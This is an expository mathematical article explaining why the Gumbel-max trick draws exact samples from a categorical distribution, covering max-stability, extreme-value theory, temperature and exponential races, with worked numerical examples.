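# Gumbel noise, max-stability and Luce's choice axiom: why the largest perturbed log-probability is an exact random sample

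## What does adding noise and taking the largest score do?

The Gumbel-max rule chooses one option at random from a finite list, with a prescribed probability for each option. It adds a separate random number from the Gumbel distribution to the logarithm of each option's probability, then chooses the option with the largest total. An option with probability 0.3 is then chosen with probability exactly 0.3. The distribution is named after Emil Julius Gumbel (1891–1966), a statistician who studied extremes such as the highest flood of a year. *FlashSampling* (Ruiz, Qin and colleagues, 2026) traces the rule to a work Gumbel published in 1954. Machine-learning researchers, who mostly call it the Gumbel-max trick, use it to draw random samples. Economists use the same construction to model how people choose between alternatives.

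### Probabilities, weights and scores

A categorical distribution assigns a probability to each option in a finite list. The running example has three options, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

We often know probabilities only up to a common factor. If an urn holds 5 red balls, 3 blue and 2 green, these counts are weights, which are positive numbers proportional to the probabilities. Normalising the weights means dividing each by their sum, 10, to get the probabilities.

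An option's score is the natural logarithm of its weight. If the weights are the probabilities, the scores in the example are log 0.5 = -0.693, log 0.3 = -1.204 and log 0.2 = -1.609. If the weights are the ball counts, the scores are 1.609, 1.099 and 0.693. Each score is then higher by log 10, about 2.303, because multiplying a weight by 10 adds log 10 to its logarithm.

To get from scores back to probabilities, exponentiate every score and divide by the sum. This map is the softmax. For scores $a_1, \dots, a_n$ it gives option $i$ the probability

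$$p_i = \frac{e^{a_i}}{e^{a_1} + \dots + e^{a_n}}.$$

Scores are convenient for a statistical model to output because they can be any real numbers, whereas probabilities must be non-negative and sum to 1. Adams (2013), in *The Gumbel-Max Trick for Discrete Distributions*, gives this as the common reason for using softmax, and adds that different lists of scores can give the same distribution. For example, softmax turns both lists of scores above into 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

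The argmax of a list of numbers is the position of the largest one. For the list 2, 7, 4, the maximum is 7 and the argmax is the second position. The Gumbel-max rule takes the argmax as its choice and produces the maximum as a by-product.

### The usual method: cutting up an interval

The usual way to draw from a categorical distribution uses one random number $U$, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The method divides that interval into one piece per option, each as long as the option's probability. If three options have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, option 1 gets the piece from 0 to 0.5, option 2 the piece from 0.5 to 0.8, and option 3 the piece from 0.8 to 1. The option whose piece contains $U$ is the sample. The chance that $U$ lands in a piece equals the piece's length, so each option is drawn with its own probability.

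Devroye (2006), in *Nonuniform Random Variate Generation*, writes this as a search through partial sums. The running sum starts at the first probability, 0.5. As long as $U$ is larger than the running sum, the search moves to the next option and adds its probability. For $U$ = 0.90, the search passes 0.5 and 0.8 and stops at 1.0, selecting option 3.

The method requires adding up all the weights before choosing. With weights 5, 3 and 2, the pieces cover an interval of length 10, so a random number between 0 and 1 would always land in the first piece. One can either divide the weights by their total, 10, or multiply the random number by it, as the program in Graduate Descent's *Gumbel-Max Trick* does. Multiplying turns $U$ = 0.65 into 6.5, which lies between 5 and 8 and selects option 2.

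### Gumbel noise

The distribution function of a random variable is the function $F(x)$ that gives the probability of a value of at most $x$. For a uniform number between 0 and 1 it is simply $F(x) = x$ on that range. The Gumbel distribution has the distribution function

$$F(x) = \exp\left(-\exp\left(-\frac{x-m}{s}\right)\right),$$

where $m$ is the location, which slides the distribution along the line, and $s > 0$ is the scale, which stretches it. The standard Gumbel distribution has $m = 0$ and $s = 1$. Older papers call the distribution the double exponential, for the obvious reason. (Some authors use that name for the Laplace distribution, which is something else.)

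The density, which shows how concentrated the probability is around each value, peaks at the location $m$, but the mean is $m + 0.577s$, where 0.577 is Euler's constant to three decimal places. The variance is $\pi^2 s^2/6$, about $1.645s^2$, so the standard deviation is about $1.28s$.

The mean and mode differ because the distribution is skewed, with a long right tail and almost no left tail. A standard Gumbel variable exceeds 3 with probability 0.049 and falls below -3 with probability $\exp(-e^3)$, about two in a billion. The noise therefore occasionally raises an option's score by a large amount, but almost never lowers it by as much.

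Drawing a standard Gumbel number takes one uniform number $U$ and two logarithms:

$$G = -\log(-\log U).$$

$G$ is at most $x$ exactly when $-\log U$ is at least $e^{-x}$, or equivalently when $U$ is at most $\exp(-e^{-x})$. Since $U$ is uniform, this happens with probability $\exp(-e^{-x})$, which is the standard Gumbel distribution function. Devroye lists the formula for $G$ among the standard cases of the inversion method, which applies the inverse of a distribution function to a uniform number. Multiplying $G$ by $s$ and adding $m$ gives Gumbel noise with scale $s$ and location $m$.

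Sources define the Gumbel distribution differently, and one of the differences changes the sampling probabilities. The textbook *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) subtracts 0.577 from the standard variable to make its mean zero. This doesn't change which total is largest, because it lowers every total by the same amount. (The book also mistakenly gives the variance at scale $s$ as $s^2$. It should be $\pi^2 s^2/6$, because shifting a variable does not change its variance.) The online reference MathWorld uses "Gumbel distribution" for the mirror image, the version for minima, which has its long tail on the left and its mean at $m - 0.577s$. Adding this noise to the three scores in the example and taking the largest total selects the options with probabilities of about 0.533, 0.298 and 0.170, an error small enough to miss in a quick test.

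### The rule, and one draw by hand

Two random numbers are independent when learning the value of one leaves the probabilities for the other as they were. The Gumbel-max rule takes scores $a_1, \dots, a_n$, draws independent standard Gumbel numbers $G_1, \dots, G_n$, one for each option, and chooses

$$\operatorname{argmax}_i \,(a_i + G_i).$$

Option $i$ wins with probability $e^{a_i}/(e^{a_1} + \dots + e^{a_n})$, the softmax probability. If the scores are the logarithms of probabilities, each option wins with exactly its own probability. Ties need no special rule because the noise is continuous, so two totals are equal with probability zero. An option of probability zero has a score of minus infinity, which adding noise doesn't change, so it never wins.

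Suppose that the three uniform numbers for the example turn out to be 0.20, 0.90 and 0.50.

| Option | Probability | Score | Uniform number | Gumbel noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | -0.693 | 0.20 | -0.476 | -1.169 |
| 2 | 0.3 | -1.204 | 0.90 | 2.250 | 1.046 |
| 3 | 0.2 | -1.609 | 0.50 | 0.367 | -1.243 |

For option 1, -log 0.20 is 1.609, and -log 1.609 is -0.476. Adding this to the score of -0.693 gives -1.169. The same steps give the other two rows. Option 2 has the largest total, so the rule chooses it.

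Option 2's score was half a unit below option 1's before the noise was added, and it won because its noise was high. Given the other two totals, any noise above 0.035 would have been enough, which corresponds to any uniform number above about 0.381. This threshold changes with the noise added to the other options. Option 2's overall probability of winning, 0.3, is its chance of exceeding the threshold, averaged over all the values the threshold might take.

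Each new choice requires new noise. Repeating the calculation with the same three uniform numbers would return option 2 every time.

Interval-cutting would have needed only one uniform number, and with the first of the three, 0.20, it would have chosen option 1. The two methods can choose different options on a given draw, even though both choose each option with the same probability.

### Why the weights need no normalising

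If we repeat the draw with the ball counts 5, 3 and 2 as weights, every score rises by 2.303, and so does every total. The totals become 1.134, 3.349 and 1.060, so option 2 still leads option 1 by 2.215. Adding a positive constant to every number in a list raises the maximum but does not change the argmax.

Dividing all the weights by their sum is the same as subtracting the logarithm of that sum from every score. This does not change which score is largest, so the rule works directly on unnormalised scores, without computing the sum.

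A good part of the rule's practical appeal is that it doesn't need normalised probabilities. In *Exact Discrete Stochastic Simulation with Deep-Learning-Scale Gradient Optimization* (2026), the options are chemical reactions, each with a propensity, the rate at which it tends to occur. To pick the next reaction, the simulation can add noise to the logarithms of the propensities without first computing their total. JAX, a numerical computing library, has a categorical sampling function that accepts unnormalised log-probabilities and applies the Gumbel-max rule to them by default. Ruiz and colleagues use the rule to pick the next token, a word or piece of a word, in text that a language model generates. Their main test setting has 151,936 candidates at each step, and they stress that an exact sample requires only the index of the largest noisy score, with no softmax. The rule does need one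 random number for each option, whereas interval-cutting needs only one in total.

### The scale of the noise acts as a temperature

Now let the noise have scale $s > 0$ instead of 1, so that the total for option $i$ is $a_i + sG_i$. Dividing every total by $s$ does not change which is largest, so the winner is also the option with the largest $a_i/s + G_i$. This is the original rule applied to the scores $a_i/s$, so the choice probabilities are the softmax of those scores.

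Physicists and machine-learning researchers call such a divisor a temperature. It raises each original probability to the power $1/s$ and then normalises the results.

| Noise scale | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.658 | 0.237 | 0.105 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 |
| 2 | 0.415 | 0.322 | 0.263 |

Option 1, the most likely, almost always wins when the noise scale is close to zero, but each option wins about a third of the time when the scale is so large that the noise swamps the differences between the scores. In the hand-worked draw, with the same three uniform numbers, option 2 keeps winning as the scale falls to about 0.187. Below that, its noise is too small to make up the deficit, so option 1 wins.

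*A Review of the Gumbel-max Trick and its Extensions for Discrete Stochasticity* (Huijben, Kool and colleagues, 2022) shows that dividing the scores by a temperature $T$ and adding noise of scale $s$ gives samples at temperature $Ts$. Only a scale of 1 therefore keeps the original probabilities. Shifting the location of all the noise by $m$ shifts every total by $m$, so the winner stays the same.

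### What needs explaining

Interval-cutting represents each option's probability as the length of a piece. The Gumbel-max rule instead adds noise to each option's log-weight and picks the option with the largest result. Each option still wins with probability equal to its weight divided by the sum of all the weights, although the rule never exponentiates a log-weight or computes that sum.

Other kinds of noise do not, in general, reproduce the original probabilities exactly. If the Gumbel numbers are replaced with uniform ones of the same variance, spread evenly over an interval about 4.44 wide, the three options win with probabilities of about 0.489, 0.308 and 0.203 instead of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* points out that the probabilities for normal (bell-shaped) noise have no closed formula, because computing them requires integrating the distribution function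 of the largest of several normal variables.

We need to explain why this rule gives exactly the right probabilities and why the noise must be Gumbel. *A\* Sampling* (Maddison, Tarlow and Minka, 2014) connects the rule with two properties of Gumbel variables. One is max-stability, which means that the largest total also has a Gumbel distribution. The other is Luce's choice axiom, under which removing some options only renormalises the probabilities of the rest.

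## What is max-stability, and why does the Gumbel distribution have it?

Max-stability concerns the size of the largest total, regardless of which option has it. With Gumbel noise, the largest total is also a Gumbel variable, with the same spread as each separate total. Most distributions lack this property; for example, the largest of ten normal variables is not normal.

### Taking a maximum multiplies distribution functions

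The largest of several numbers is at most $x$ exactly when every one of them is at most $x$. If the numbers are independent, the probability of this is the product of their separate probabilities. For example, the larger of two dice rolls is at most 4 with probability 4/6 × 4/6 = 4/9. In general, if $X_1, \dots, X_n$ are independent with distribution functions $F_1, \dots, F_n$, their maximum has the distribution function $F_1(x)F_2(x)\cdots F_n(x)$. If they all have the same distribution function $F$, this product is $F(x)^n$.

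For the standard Gumbel distribution, $F(x) = \exp(-e^{-x})$. Raising it to the power $n$ multiplies the inner exponential by $n$, and because $n = e^{\log n}$, the exponent can absorb that factor:

$$F(x)^n = \exp(-n e^{-x}) = \exp\left(-e^{-(x - \log n)}\right) = F(x - \log n).$$

The largest of $n$ standard Gumbel numbers therefore has the same distribution as a single one plus $\log n$. With ten of them, the mean rises from 0.577 to 2.880, while the standard deviation stays at 1.28. The largest of ten standard normals, by contrast, has mean 1.54 and standard deviation 0.59, and its distribution is skewed to the right, so no shift or change of scale makes it normal.

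### Three properties that share a name

Under the usual definition of max-stability, taking the maximum may stretch or shrink a distribution as well as shift it. Hashorva and Ievlev (2025), in *Max-stable distributions and copulas*, call a distribution max-stable if, for every $n$, the largest of $n$ independent draws has the same distribution as $a_n X + b_n$ for some constants $a_n > 0$ and $b_n$, where $X$ is a single draw.

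Three families satisfy this definition: the Gumbel, the Fréchet and the Weibull. The constants in the table come from the University of Manchester's *The Extremal types theorem*, and $\alpha$ is any positive number.

| Family | Distribution function | The largest of $n$ copies is distributed as |
|---|---|---|
| Gumbel | $\exp(-e^{-x})$ | one copy plus $\log n$ |
| Fréchet | $\exp(-x^{-\alpha})$ for $x > 0$ | one copy times $n^{1/\alpha}$ |
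| Reversed Weibull | $\exp(-(-x)^{\alpha})$ for $x < 0$ | one copy times $n^{-1/\alpha}$ |

If $G$ is a standard Gumbel variable, then $e^{G/\alpha}$ has the Fréchet distribution and $-e^{-G/\alpha}$ has the reversed Weibull. Both functions are increasing, so the largest of several copies of $G$ stays the largest after either transformation. Adding $\log n$ to $G$ multiplies the Fréchet variable by $n^{1/\alpha}$ and the reversed Weibull variable by $n^{-1/\alpha}$.

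The Gumbel distribution also has a stricter property, stability under shifts alone, which requires $a_n = 1$ for every $n$. The Fréchet and reversed Weibull distributions lack this property because the spread of the maximum grows with $n$ for the Fréchet and shrinks for the reversed Weibull.

The totals $a_i + G_i$ in the Gumbel-max rule are not identically distributed, because each has its own location, the score $a_i$. The rule therefore needs a third property, closure under maxima, which means that the largest of several independent Gumbel variables with different locations but a common scale is also Gumbel with that scale. Maddison and colleagues call this closure max-stability, although Hashorva and Ievlev's definition of the term does not mention different locations.

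Stability under shifts is the special case of closure in which all the locations are equal. The functional equation below will show that only the Gumbel distribution satisfies either condition, even though closure looks more demanding.

### Gumbel variables with different locations

Let $X_1, \dots, X_n$ be independent Gumbel variables with locations $m_1, \dots, m_n$ and a common scale $s$. The distribution function of their maximum is the product

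$$\prod_{i=1}^n \exp\left(-e^{-(x-m_i)/s}\right) = \exp\left(-e^{-x/s}\sum_{i=1}^n e^{m_i/s}\right).$$

The sum on the right does not involve $x$, so we can write it as $e^{M/s}$, where

$$M = s \log\left(e^{m_1/s} + \dots + e^{m_n/s}\right).$$

The product is then $\exp(-e^{-(x-M)/s})$, which is the Gumbel distribution function with location $M$ and scale $s$. This proves closure.

With $s = 1$, the new location is the logarithm of the summed exponentials, a function programmers call log-sum-exp. It is at least as large as the largest $m_i$ and exceeds it by at most $\log n$. If all the locations are equal, it exceeds them by exactly $\log n$, which is the shift for identical copies. If one location is far above the rest, log-sum-exp barely exceeds it, because the other variables hardly ever produce the maximum.

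The proof depends on the common scale, which lets $e^{-x/s}$ factor out of the sum. For two Gumbel variables with location 0 and scales 1 and 2, the product of their distribution functions is $\exp(-(e^{-x} + e^{-x/2}))$. No single exponential equals that sum for all $x$, so the maximum is not Gumbel.

### The largest total in the running example

In the example, the exponentials of the scores are the probabilities, which sum to 1, and the logarithm of 1 is 0. The largest of the three totals is therefore a standard Gumbel variable, with mean 0.577 and standard deviation 1.28. The same holds for a list of probabilities of any length, provided the scores are their logarithms.

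In the draw worked by hand, the largest total was 1.046. A standard Gumbel variable is at most 1.046 with probability 0.70, so about three draws in ten would produce a larger maximum.

The result also applies to any subset of the options, as Maddison and colleagues state explicitly. The larger of the totals for options 2 and 3 is a Gumbel variable with location log(0.3 + 0.2), or -0.693. Option 1's total has exactly the same distribution, so it has an even chance of exceeding the larger of the other two.

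If the scores are the logarithms of the ball counts 5, 3 and 2, the largest total has location log 10, or 2.303, and mean 2.880. The size of the maximum, unlike the choice of an option, depends on the total weight, so averaging the maximum over many fresh draws and subtracting 0.577 estimates the logarithm of that weight.

A single draw can estimate the total poorly. The hand-worked draw had a maximum of 3.349 with these weights. Subtracting 0.577 and exponentiating gives an estimate of about 16, when the true total is 10. Maddison and colleagues give the variance of the average over $N$ independent draws as $\pi^2/6N$, so a hundred draws leave a standard error of about 0.13 in the logarithm, or roughly 13 percent in the total. Ten thousand draws reduce it to about 1.3 percent.

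This method becomes useful when there are too many options to add up but a search can still find the largest total. The algorithm that Maddison and colleagues call A\* sampling does this for continuous distributions, where the options are all the points of a space. It uses upper bounds to rule out regions that cannot contain the largest total, and generates noise only where needed. Along with the chosen point, it returns the maximum, which is an exact draw from a Gumbel distribution. The location of that distribution is the logarithm of the total weight, which is an integral here rather than a sum.

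### Why only the Gumbel distribution shifts without stretching

Suppose that some distribution function $F$ is stable under shifts alone. Then for every whole number $k$ there is a constant $b_k$ such that

$$F(x)^k = F(x + b_k) \quad \text{for all } x.$$

Yellott (1977) derives this equation in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment* by duplicating every option on a menu $k$ times. A constant random variable satisfies the equation trivially, with $b_k = 0$, so we exclude that case. Every other solution is a Gumbel distribution, and the equations for $k = 2$ and $k = 3$ are enough to prove this.

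$F$ never equals 0 or 1. If $F$ were 0 up to some finite point, $b_2$ would have to be zero, because squaring $F$ does not change the set of points where it is 0, while a nonzero shift moves that set. Then $F(x)^2 = F(x)$ for all $x$, so $F$ could only take the values 0 and 1, and the variable would be constant. The same reasoning excludes points where $F$ is 1. Since $F$ lies strictly between 0 and 1, raising it to a higher power lowers it, so $b_2$ and $b_3$ are negative. We write $c_2 = -b_2$ and $c_3 = -b_3$ for the corresponding positive distances.

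Now take logarithms twice, and define

$$h(x) = -\log(-\log F(x)).$$

This function never decreases, because $F$ never decreases. Raising $F$ to the power $k$ multiplies $-\log F$ by $k$, which lowers $h$ by $\log k$. The equation therefore becomes

$$h(x + c_k) = h(x) + \log k.$$

From any starting point, moving right by $c_2$ raises $h$ by log 2, and moving right by $c_3$ raises it by log 3. For a Gumbel distribution, $h$ is the straight line $h(x) = (x - m)/s$. We still have to show that $h$ must be a straight line.

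The distances $c_2$ and $c_3$ are in the same ratio as log 2 and log 3. To see this, take any whole number $m$ and find the $n$ for which $3^m$ lies between $2^n$ and $2^{n+1}$. Then $m$ moves of length $c_3$ raise $h$ by more than $n$ moves of length $c_2$, and by less than $n + 1$ such moves. Because $h$ never decreases, a larger rise requires a larger distance, so

$$n c_2 < m c_3 < (n+1) c_2.$$

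If we divide by $m c_2$, we find that $c_3/c_2$ lies between $n/m$ and $(n+1)/m$. The ratio $\log 3/\log 2$ lies between the same two fractions, so the two ratios differ by less than $1/m$. Since $m$ can be as large as we like, they are equal. So $c_2 = s\log 2$ and $c_3 = s\log 3$ for some positive number $s$.

Combining moves to the right and to the left takes us from 0 to any point of the form $s \log r$, where $r$ is a power of 2 divided by a power of 3. At each of these points, $h(s\log r) = h(0) + \log r$, so they all lie on the line $h(0) + x/s$. Fractions of this kind come arbitrarily close to every positive number, because log 3/log 2 is irrational. The points therefore leave no gaps on the line. Between two neighbouring points $h$ can neither fall below its value on the left nor rise above its value on the right, so it has no room to leave the line. Thus $h(x) = h(0) + x/s$ everywhere,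 and undoing the two logarithms gives

$$F(x) = \exp\left(-e^{-(x/s + h(0))}\right),$$

which is a Gumbel distribution with scale $s$ and location $-s\,h(0)$.

The argument's only regularity assumption is that $F$ never decreases, which is true of every distribution function. We used it once to compare the distances and once to fill in the line between the points. The proof doesn't assume that $F$ is continuous or has a density, though both follow from the conclusion. Smith and Weissman, in *Extreme Values*, use monotonicity at the corresponding step of a more general proof and remark that measurability, a weaker condition, would also be enough.

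Max-stability for a single value of $k$ would not be enough to make a distribution Gumbel. Let $h(x) = x + 0.05\sin(2\pi x/\log 2)$, which increases everywhere and rises by exactly $\log 2$ whenever $x$ increases by $\log 2$. The distribution with CDF $\exp(-e^{-h(x)})$ is not Gumbel, yet the larger of two independent copies has the same distribution as one copy plus $\log 2$. The largest of three copies does not have the same distribution as one copy plus $\log 3$, because the sine wave repeats every $\log 2$ and $\log 3$ is not a whole multiple of $\log 2$.

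Yellott proves the result differently. He exponentiates the variable, which turns shifts into multiplications, and applies a theorem about limits of rescaled maxima of positive variables. The limit has to be a Fréchet distribution, and the logarithm of a Fréchet variable has a Gumbel distribution. He traces the functional equation to a 1928 paper by the statisticians Ronald Fisher and L. H. C. Tippett, who encountered it while studying the maximum of a very large sample.

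### Maxima of other variables

The maximum of $n$ Gumbel variables is exactly Gumbel for every $n$. For many other variables, it becomes Gumbel only in the limit. The simplest case is an exponential variable with mean 1, which exceeds any positive $x$ with probability $e^{-x}$. Take the largest of $n$ independent copies and subtract $\log n$. The result is at most $x$ with probability

$$\left(1 - e^{-(x + \log n)}\right)^n = \left(1 - \frac{e^{-x}}{n}\right)^n,$$

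provided that $x + \log n$ is positive. As $n$ grows, this approaches $\exp(-e^{-x})$, the standard Gumbel distribution function.

| Number of exponential variables | Probability of at most -1 | Probability of at most 0 | Probability of at most 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.632 |
| 10 | 0.042 | 0.349 | 0.687 |
| 100 | 0.064 | 0.366 | 0.692 |
| Gumbel limit | 0.066 | 0.368 | 0.692 |

This example also explains why Euler's constant is the mean of the Gumbel distribution. Suppose $n$ light bulbs have exponential lifetimes with mean 1. Exponential lifetimes are memoryless, so a bulb that has burned for a year can be expected to last as much longer as a new one. The wait for the first failure averages $1/n$, the further wait for the second averages $1/(n-1)$, and so on. The last bulb therefore fails after an average of $1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/n$. Subtracting $\log n$ leaves 0.626 for ten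 bulbs and 0.582 for a hundred. The limit as $n$ grows, about 0.577, is Euler's constant by definition.

Fisher and Tippett asked which distributions can arise as limits in this way. The answer is called the three-types theorem. Let $X_1, X_2, \dots$ be independent variables with a common distribution, and let $M_n$ be the largest of the first $n$. If there are constants $a_n > 0$ and $b_n$ for which $(M_n - b_n)/a_n$ converges in distribution to a non-constant limit as $n$ grows, then that limit has a Gumbel, Fréchet or reversed Weibull distribution, up to shift and scale. Fréchet had found one of the three in 1927, and Fisher and Tippett identified all three in 1928. Smith and Weissman credit Boris Gnedenko with the first rigorous proof, in 1943, that there are no others.

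MathWorld's *Fisher-Tippett-Gnedenko Theorem* outlines the part of the proof which shows that any limiting distribution of maxima must be max-stable. If we divide a very large sample into $k$ equal blocks, the maximum of each block approximately follows the limiting distribution function $G$ after a suitable shift and rescaling. After the same shift and rescaling, the largest of the block maxima approximately follows $G^k$. But it is also the maximum of the whole sample, which approximately follows $G$ after a shift and rescaling of its own. Therefore $G^k$ must be a shifted and rescaled version of $G$, so $G$ is max-stable.

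To find all the max-stable distributions, Smith and Weissman take the same double logarithm $h$ and work with its inverse, the function that recovers $x$ from $h(x)$. If taking maxima never changes the scale, the inverse is a straight line and the distribution is Gumbel. Otherwise the inverse is a constant plus a multiple of an exponential function, which gives the Fréchet family if the exponential grows and the reversed Weibull if it decays. So if subtracting constants from $M_n$ produces a limit without rescaling, that limit must be Gumbel, as it is for the exponential variables.

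The limit depends on the right tail of the original distribution. Heavy-tailed variables, such as Cauchy and Pareto, lead to the Fréchet. Uniform variables, which cannot exceed a fixed bound, lead to the reversed Weibull. Normal variables lead to the Gumbel. The theorem does not guarantee that a limit exists. Smith and Weissman give the example of the distribution function $1 - 1/\log x$, for $x$ above $e$, whose tail is so heavy that no choice of constants produces a limit.

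Gumbel began studying statistical extremes in the 1930s in France, where he was living in exile and campaigning against the Nazis. According to San Diego State University's *Emil Julius Gumbel, the developer of the Gumbel distribution of statistical extremes*, he rediscovered, extended and connected results by authors who apparently did not know of one another's work. Yellott refers readers to Gumbel's 1958 book, *Statistics of Extremes*, for the theory of these limits.

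The speed of convergence depends heavily on the variables' distribution. For a hundred exponential variables, the distribution function of the shifted maximum is within 0.003 of the Gumbel limit everywhere. For normal variables, Smith and Weissman give an error of order $1/\log n$, so squaring the sample size only halves it.

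## Why does each option win with exactly its own probability?

Max-stability gives the size of the largest total, but not which option reaches it. Three short proofs show that option $i$ reaches it with probability equal to its share of the total weight.

Write $w_i = e^{a_i}$ for the weight of option $i$, $W$ for the sum of all the weights, and $X_i = a_i + G_i$ for option $i$'s total. In the running example, the weights are the probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so $W = 1$. Each total is a Gumbel variable with location $a_i$, so

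$$P(X_i \le x) = \exp\left(-e^{-(x-a_i)}\right) = \exp\left(-w_i e^{-x}\right).$$

### Integrating over the winning total

Suppose option 2's total is $x$. Option 2 wins if the other two options' totals are both below $x$. Their noise is independent, so the chance of this is the product of $\exp(-0.5e^{-x})$ and $\exp(-0.2e^{-x})$, which is $\exp(-0.7e^{-x})$.

| Option 2's total | Chance that both rivals are lower |
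|---|---|
| -1 | 0.149 |
| 0 | 0.497 |
| 1.046 (the hand-worked draw) | 0.782 |
| 3 | 0.966 |

Option 2's probability of winning is the average of this chance over all the values its total might take. For a general option $i$, the average weights each value $x$ by the density of $X_i$, which is the derivative of its distribution function, $w_i e^{-x}\exp(-w_i e^{-x})$. The rivals have total weight $W - w_i$, so

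$$P(i \text{ wins}) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} w_i e^{-x}\exp(-w_i e^{-x})\,\exp\left(-(W-w_i)e^{-x}\right)dx = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} w_i e^{-x}\exp(-We^{-x})\,dx.$$

The function $\exp(-We^{-x})$ increases from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from $-\infty$ to $\infty$, and its derivative is $We^{-x}\exp(-We^{-x})$. The last integrand is $w_i/W$ times that derivative, so the integral is $w_i/W$.

This proof uses very little about the Gumbel distribution. Liu (2025), in *The Gumbel-Max Trick and Lehmann Family*, evaluates the same integral for any continuous distribution function $F$, provided that option $i$'s total has the distribution function $F(x)^{w_i}$. Changing the variable of integration to $F(x)$ makes the result independent of the shape of $F$. Gumbel noise is useful because adding $\log w$ to a standard Gumbel variable raises its distribution function to the power $w$, so the rule can give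 each option the right power by addition.

### A race between alarms

The answer looks less like a coincidence if we turn each total into a time. Imagine an alarm that is still silent at time $t$ with probability $e^{-\lambda t}$. Its ringing time $T$ is an exponential variable with rate $\lambda$ and mean $1/\lambda$, so an alarm with twice the rate rings after half the wait, on average. Now take minus the logarithm of the ringing time:

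$$P(-\log T \le x) = P(T \ge e^{-x}) = \exp(-\lambda e^{-x}).$$

With $\lambda = w_i$, this is the distribution function of option $i$'s total. We can therefore generate the totals by giving each option $i$ an alarm with rate $w_i$ and taking $-\log T$, where $T$ is the time its alarm rings. An earlier ring gives a larger $-\log T$, so the option whose alarm rings first has the largest total.

The Gumbel-max rule already contains these alarms. Its noise is $-\log(-\log U)$, where $-\log U$ is an exponential variable with rate 1, and dividing that variable by $w_i$ gives it rate $w_i$. These are the ringing times in the hand-worked draw:

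| Option | Weight | $-\log U$ | Ringing time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.609 | 3.219 | -1.169 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.105 | 0.351 | 1.046 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.693 | 3.466 | -1.243 |

Alarm $i$ wins the race during a short interval from $t$ to $t + dt$ if it rings then and all the others are still silent. The probability of this is $w_i e^{-w_i t}dt$ times $e^{-w_j t}$ for every rival $j$, which comes to $w_i e^{-Wt}dt$. Adding up over all times gives

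$$P(i \text{ rings first}) = \int_0^\infty w_i e^{-Wt}\,dt = \frac{w_i}{W}.$$

The factor $e^{-Wt}$ is the same for every option, so whenever the first ring comes, it is 2.5 times as likely to come from alarm 1 (weight 0.5) as from alarm 3 (weight 0.2). Because this ratio is the same at every moment, it also holds for the race as a whole. Substituting $t = e^{-x}$ turns this integral into the earlier one, so the two proofs are the same calculation on different scales.

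Maddison (2016) calls this an exponential race in *A Poisson process model for Monte Carlo*. Yellott proves the rule the same way and credits the result to Holman and Marley, whom Luce and Suppes cited for it in 1965. Huijben and colleagues illustrate the race with a poster session where an average of 8 students and 2 professors arrive each hour. The first person to arrive is a student with probability 8/10.

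### Merging the rivals into one

Max-stability reduces the proof to a comparison of two variables, however many options there are. The largest total among the other options is a Gumbel variable with location $b = \log(W - w_i)$, independent of option $i$'s total. We can write it as $b + G'$, where $G'$ is standard Gumbel noise. If $G$ is option $i$'s noise, option $i$ wins when $a_i + G$ exceeds $b + G'$, that is, when $G' - G$ is less than $a_i - b$.

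To find the distribution of this difference, fix $G$ at a value $y$, take the chance that $G'$ is at most $x + y$, and average over $y$. With $v = e^{-y}$,

$$P(G' - G \le x) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{-y}\exp(-e^{-y})\exp\left(-e^{-(x+y)}\right)dy = \int_0^\infty e^{-v(1+e^{-x})}\,dv = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

This is the logistic distribution function, the S-shaped curve of logistic regression. At $x = a_i - b$, the term $e^{-x}$ equals $(W - w_i)/w_i$, so option $i$ wins with probability

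$$\frac{1}{1 + (W-w_i)/w_i} = \frac{w_i}{W}.$$

Option 2 has a score of log 0.3, or -1.204, and the largest of the other options' perturbed scores has location log 0.7, or -0.357. The gap is -0.847, where the logistic function equals 0.3.

The other options affect option $i$'s probability of winning only through the sum of their weights. If seventy options of weight 0.01 replaced options 1 and 3, option 2 would still win with probability 0.3. With normal noise, the probability is also easy to calculate for two options, because the difference between two normal variables is normal. But the maximum of several normal variables is not normal, so several other options cannot be replaced by a single one with normal noise.

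### The size of the maximum is independent of the winner

If we stop the first integral at $x$ instead of continuing to infinity, it gives the probability that option $i$ wins with a total of at most $x$:

$$P(i \text{ wins and } \max \le x) = \int_{-\infty}^{x} w_i e^{-y}\exp(-We^{-y})\,dy = \frac{w_i}{W}\,\exp(-We^{-x}).$$

The joint probability is the product of $w_i/W$, the probability that option $i$ wins, and $\exp(-We^{-x})$, the distribution function of the maximum. This holds for every option and every $x$, so the winner and the maximum are independent. For example, the three options' chances of having won are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 whether the largest total is 5 or -1.

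At the poster session, the wait for a student averages 7.5 minutes and the wait for a professor averages 30. But the wait for the first arrival averages 6 minutes, whether that person is a student or a professor.

Maddison calls it surprising that the size of the winning total is independent of which option wins. Option 1's total is on average 0.916 higher than option 3's, so one would expect option 1 to win with larger totals than option 3 does.

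| Option | Average total over all draws | Average total when it wins | Average noise when it wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | -0.116 | 0.577 | 1.270 |
| 2 | -0.627 | 0.577 | 1.781 |
| 3 | -1.032 | 0.577 | 2.187 |

An option with a low score wins only when its noise is unusually high. Any kind of noise would produce some compensation of this sort, but with Gumbel noise it is exact, so the winning total has the same distribution, not just the same average, whichever option wins. Uniform noise doesn't do this because it has an upper limit. Option 1's total can be up to 0.511 above option 2's highest possible total, and a winning total in that range must belong to option 1.

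*Invariance of the distribution of the maximum* (Fosgerau, Lindberg and colleagues, 2015) describes a contest that helps explain the exact compensation. Several firms hire scientists, each scientist has one idea of random value, and the firm with the best idea wins. Suppose three firms hire 5, 3 and 2 scientists. All ten draw from the same distribution, so each is equally likely to have had the best idea, however good that idea is. The largest firm wins half the time because it has half the scientists, but its winning ideas are no better than those of the smallest firm.

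If each idea's value is a standard Gumbel variable, the best idea in each firm is a Gumbel variable with location log 5, log 3 or log 2. The contest is then the Gumbel-max rule applied to the ball counts. The integral extends the result to weights that are not whole numbers.

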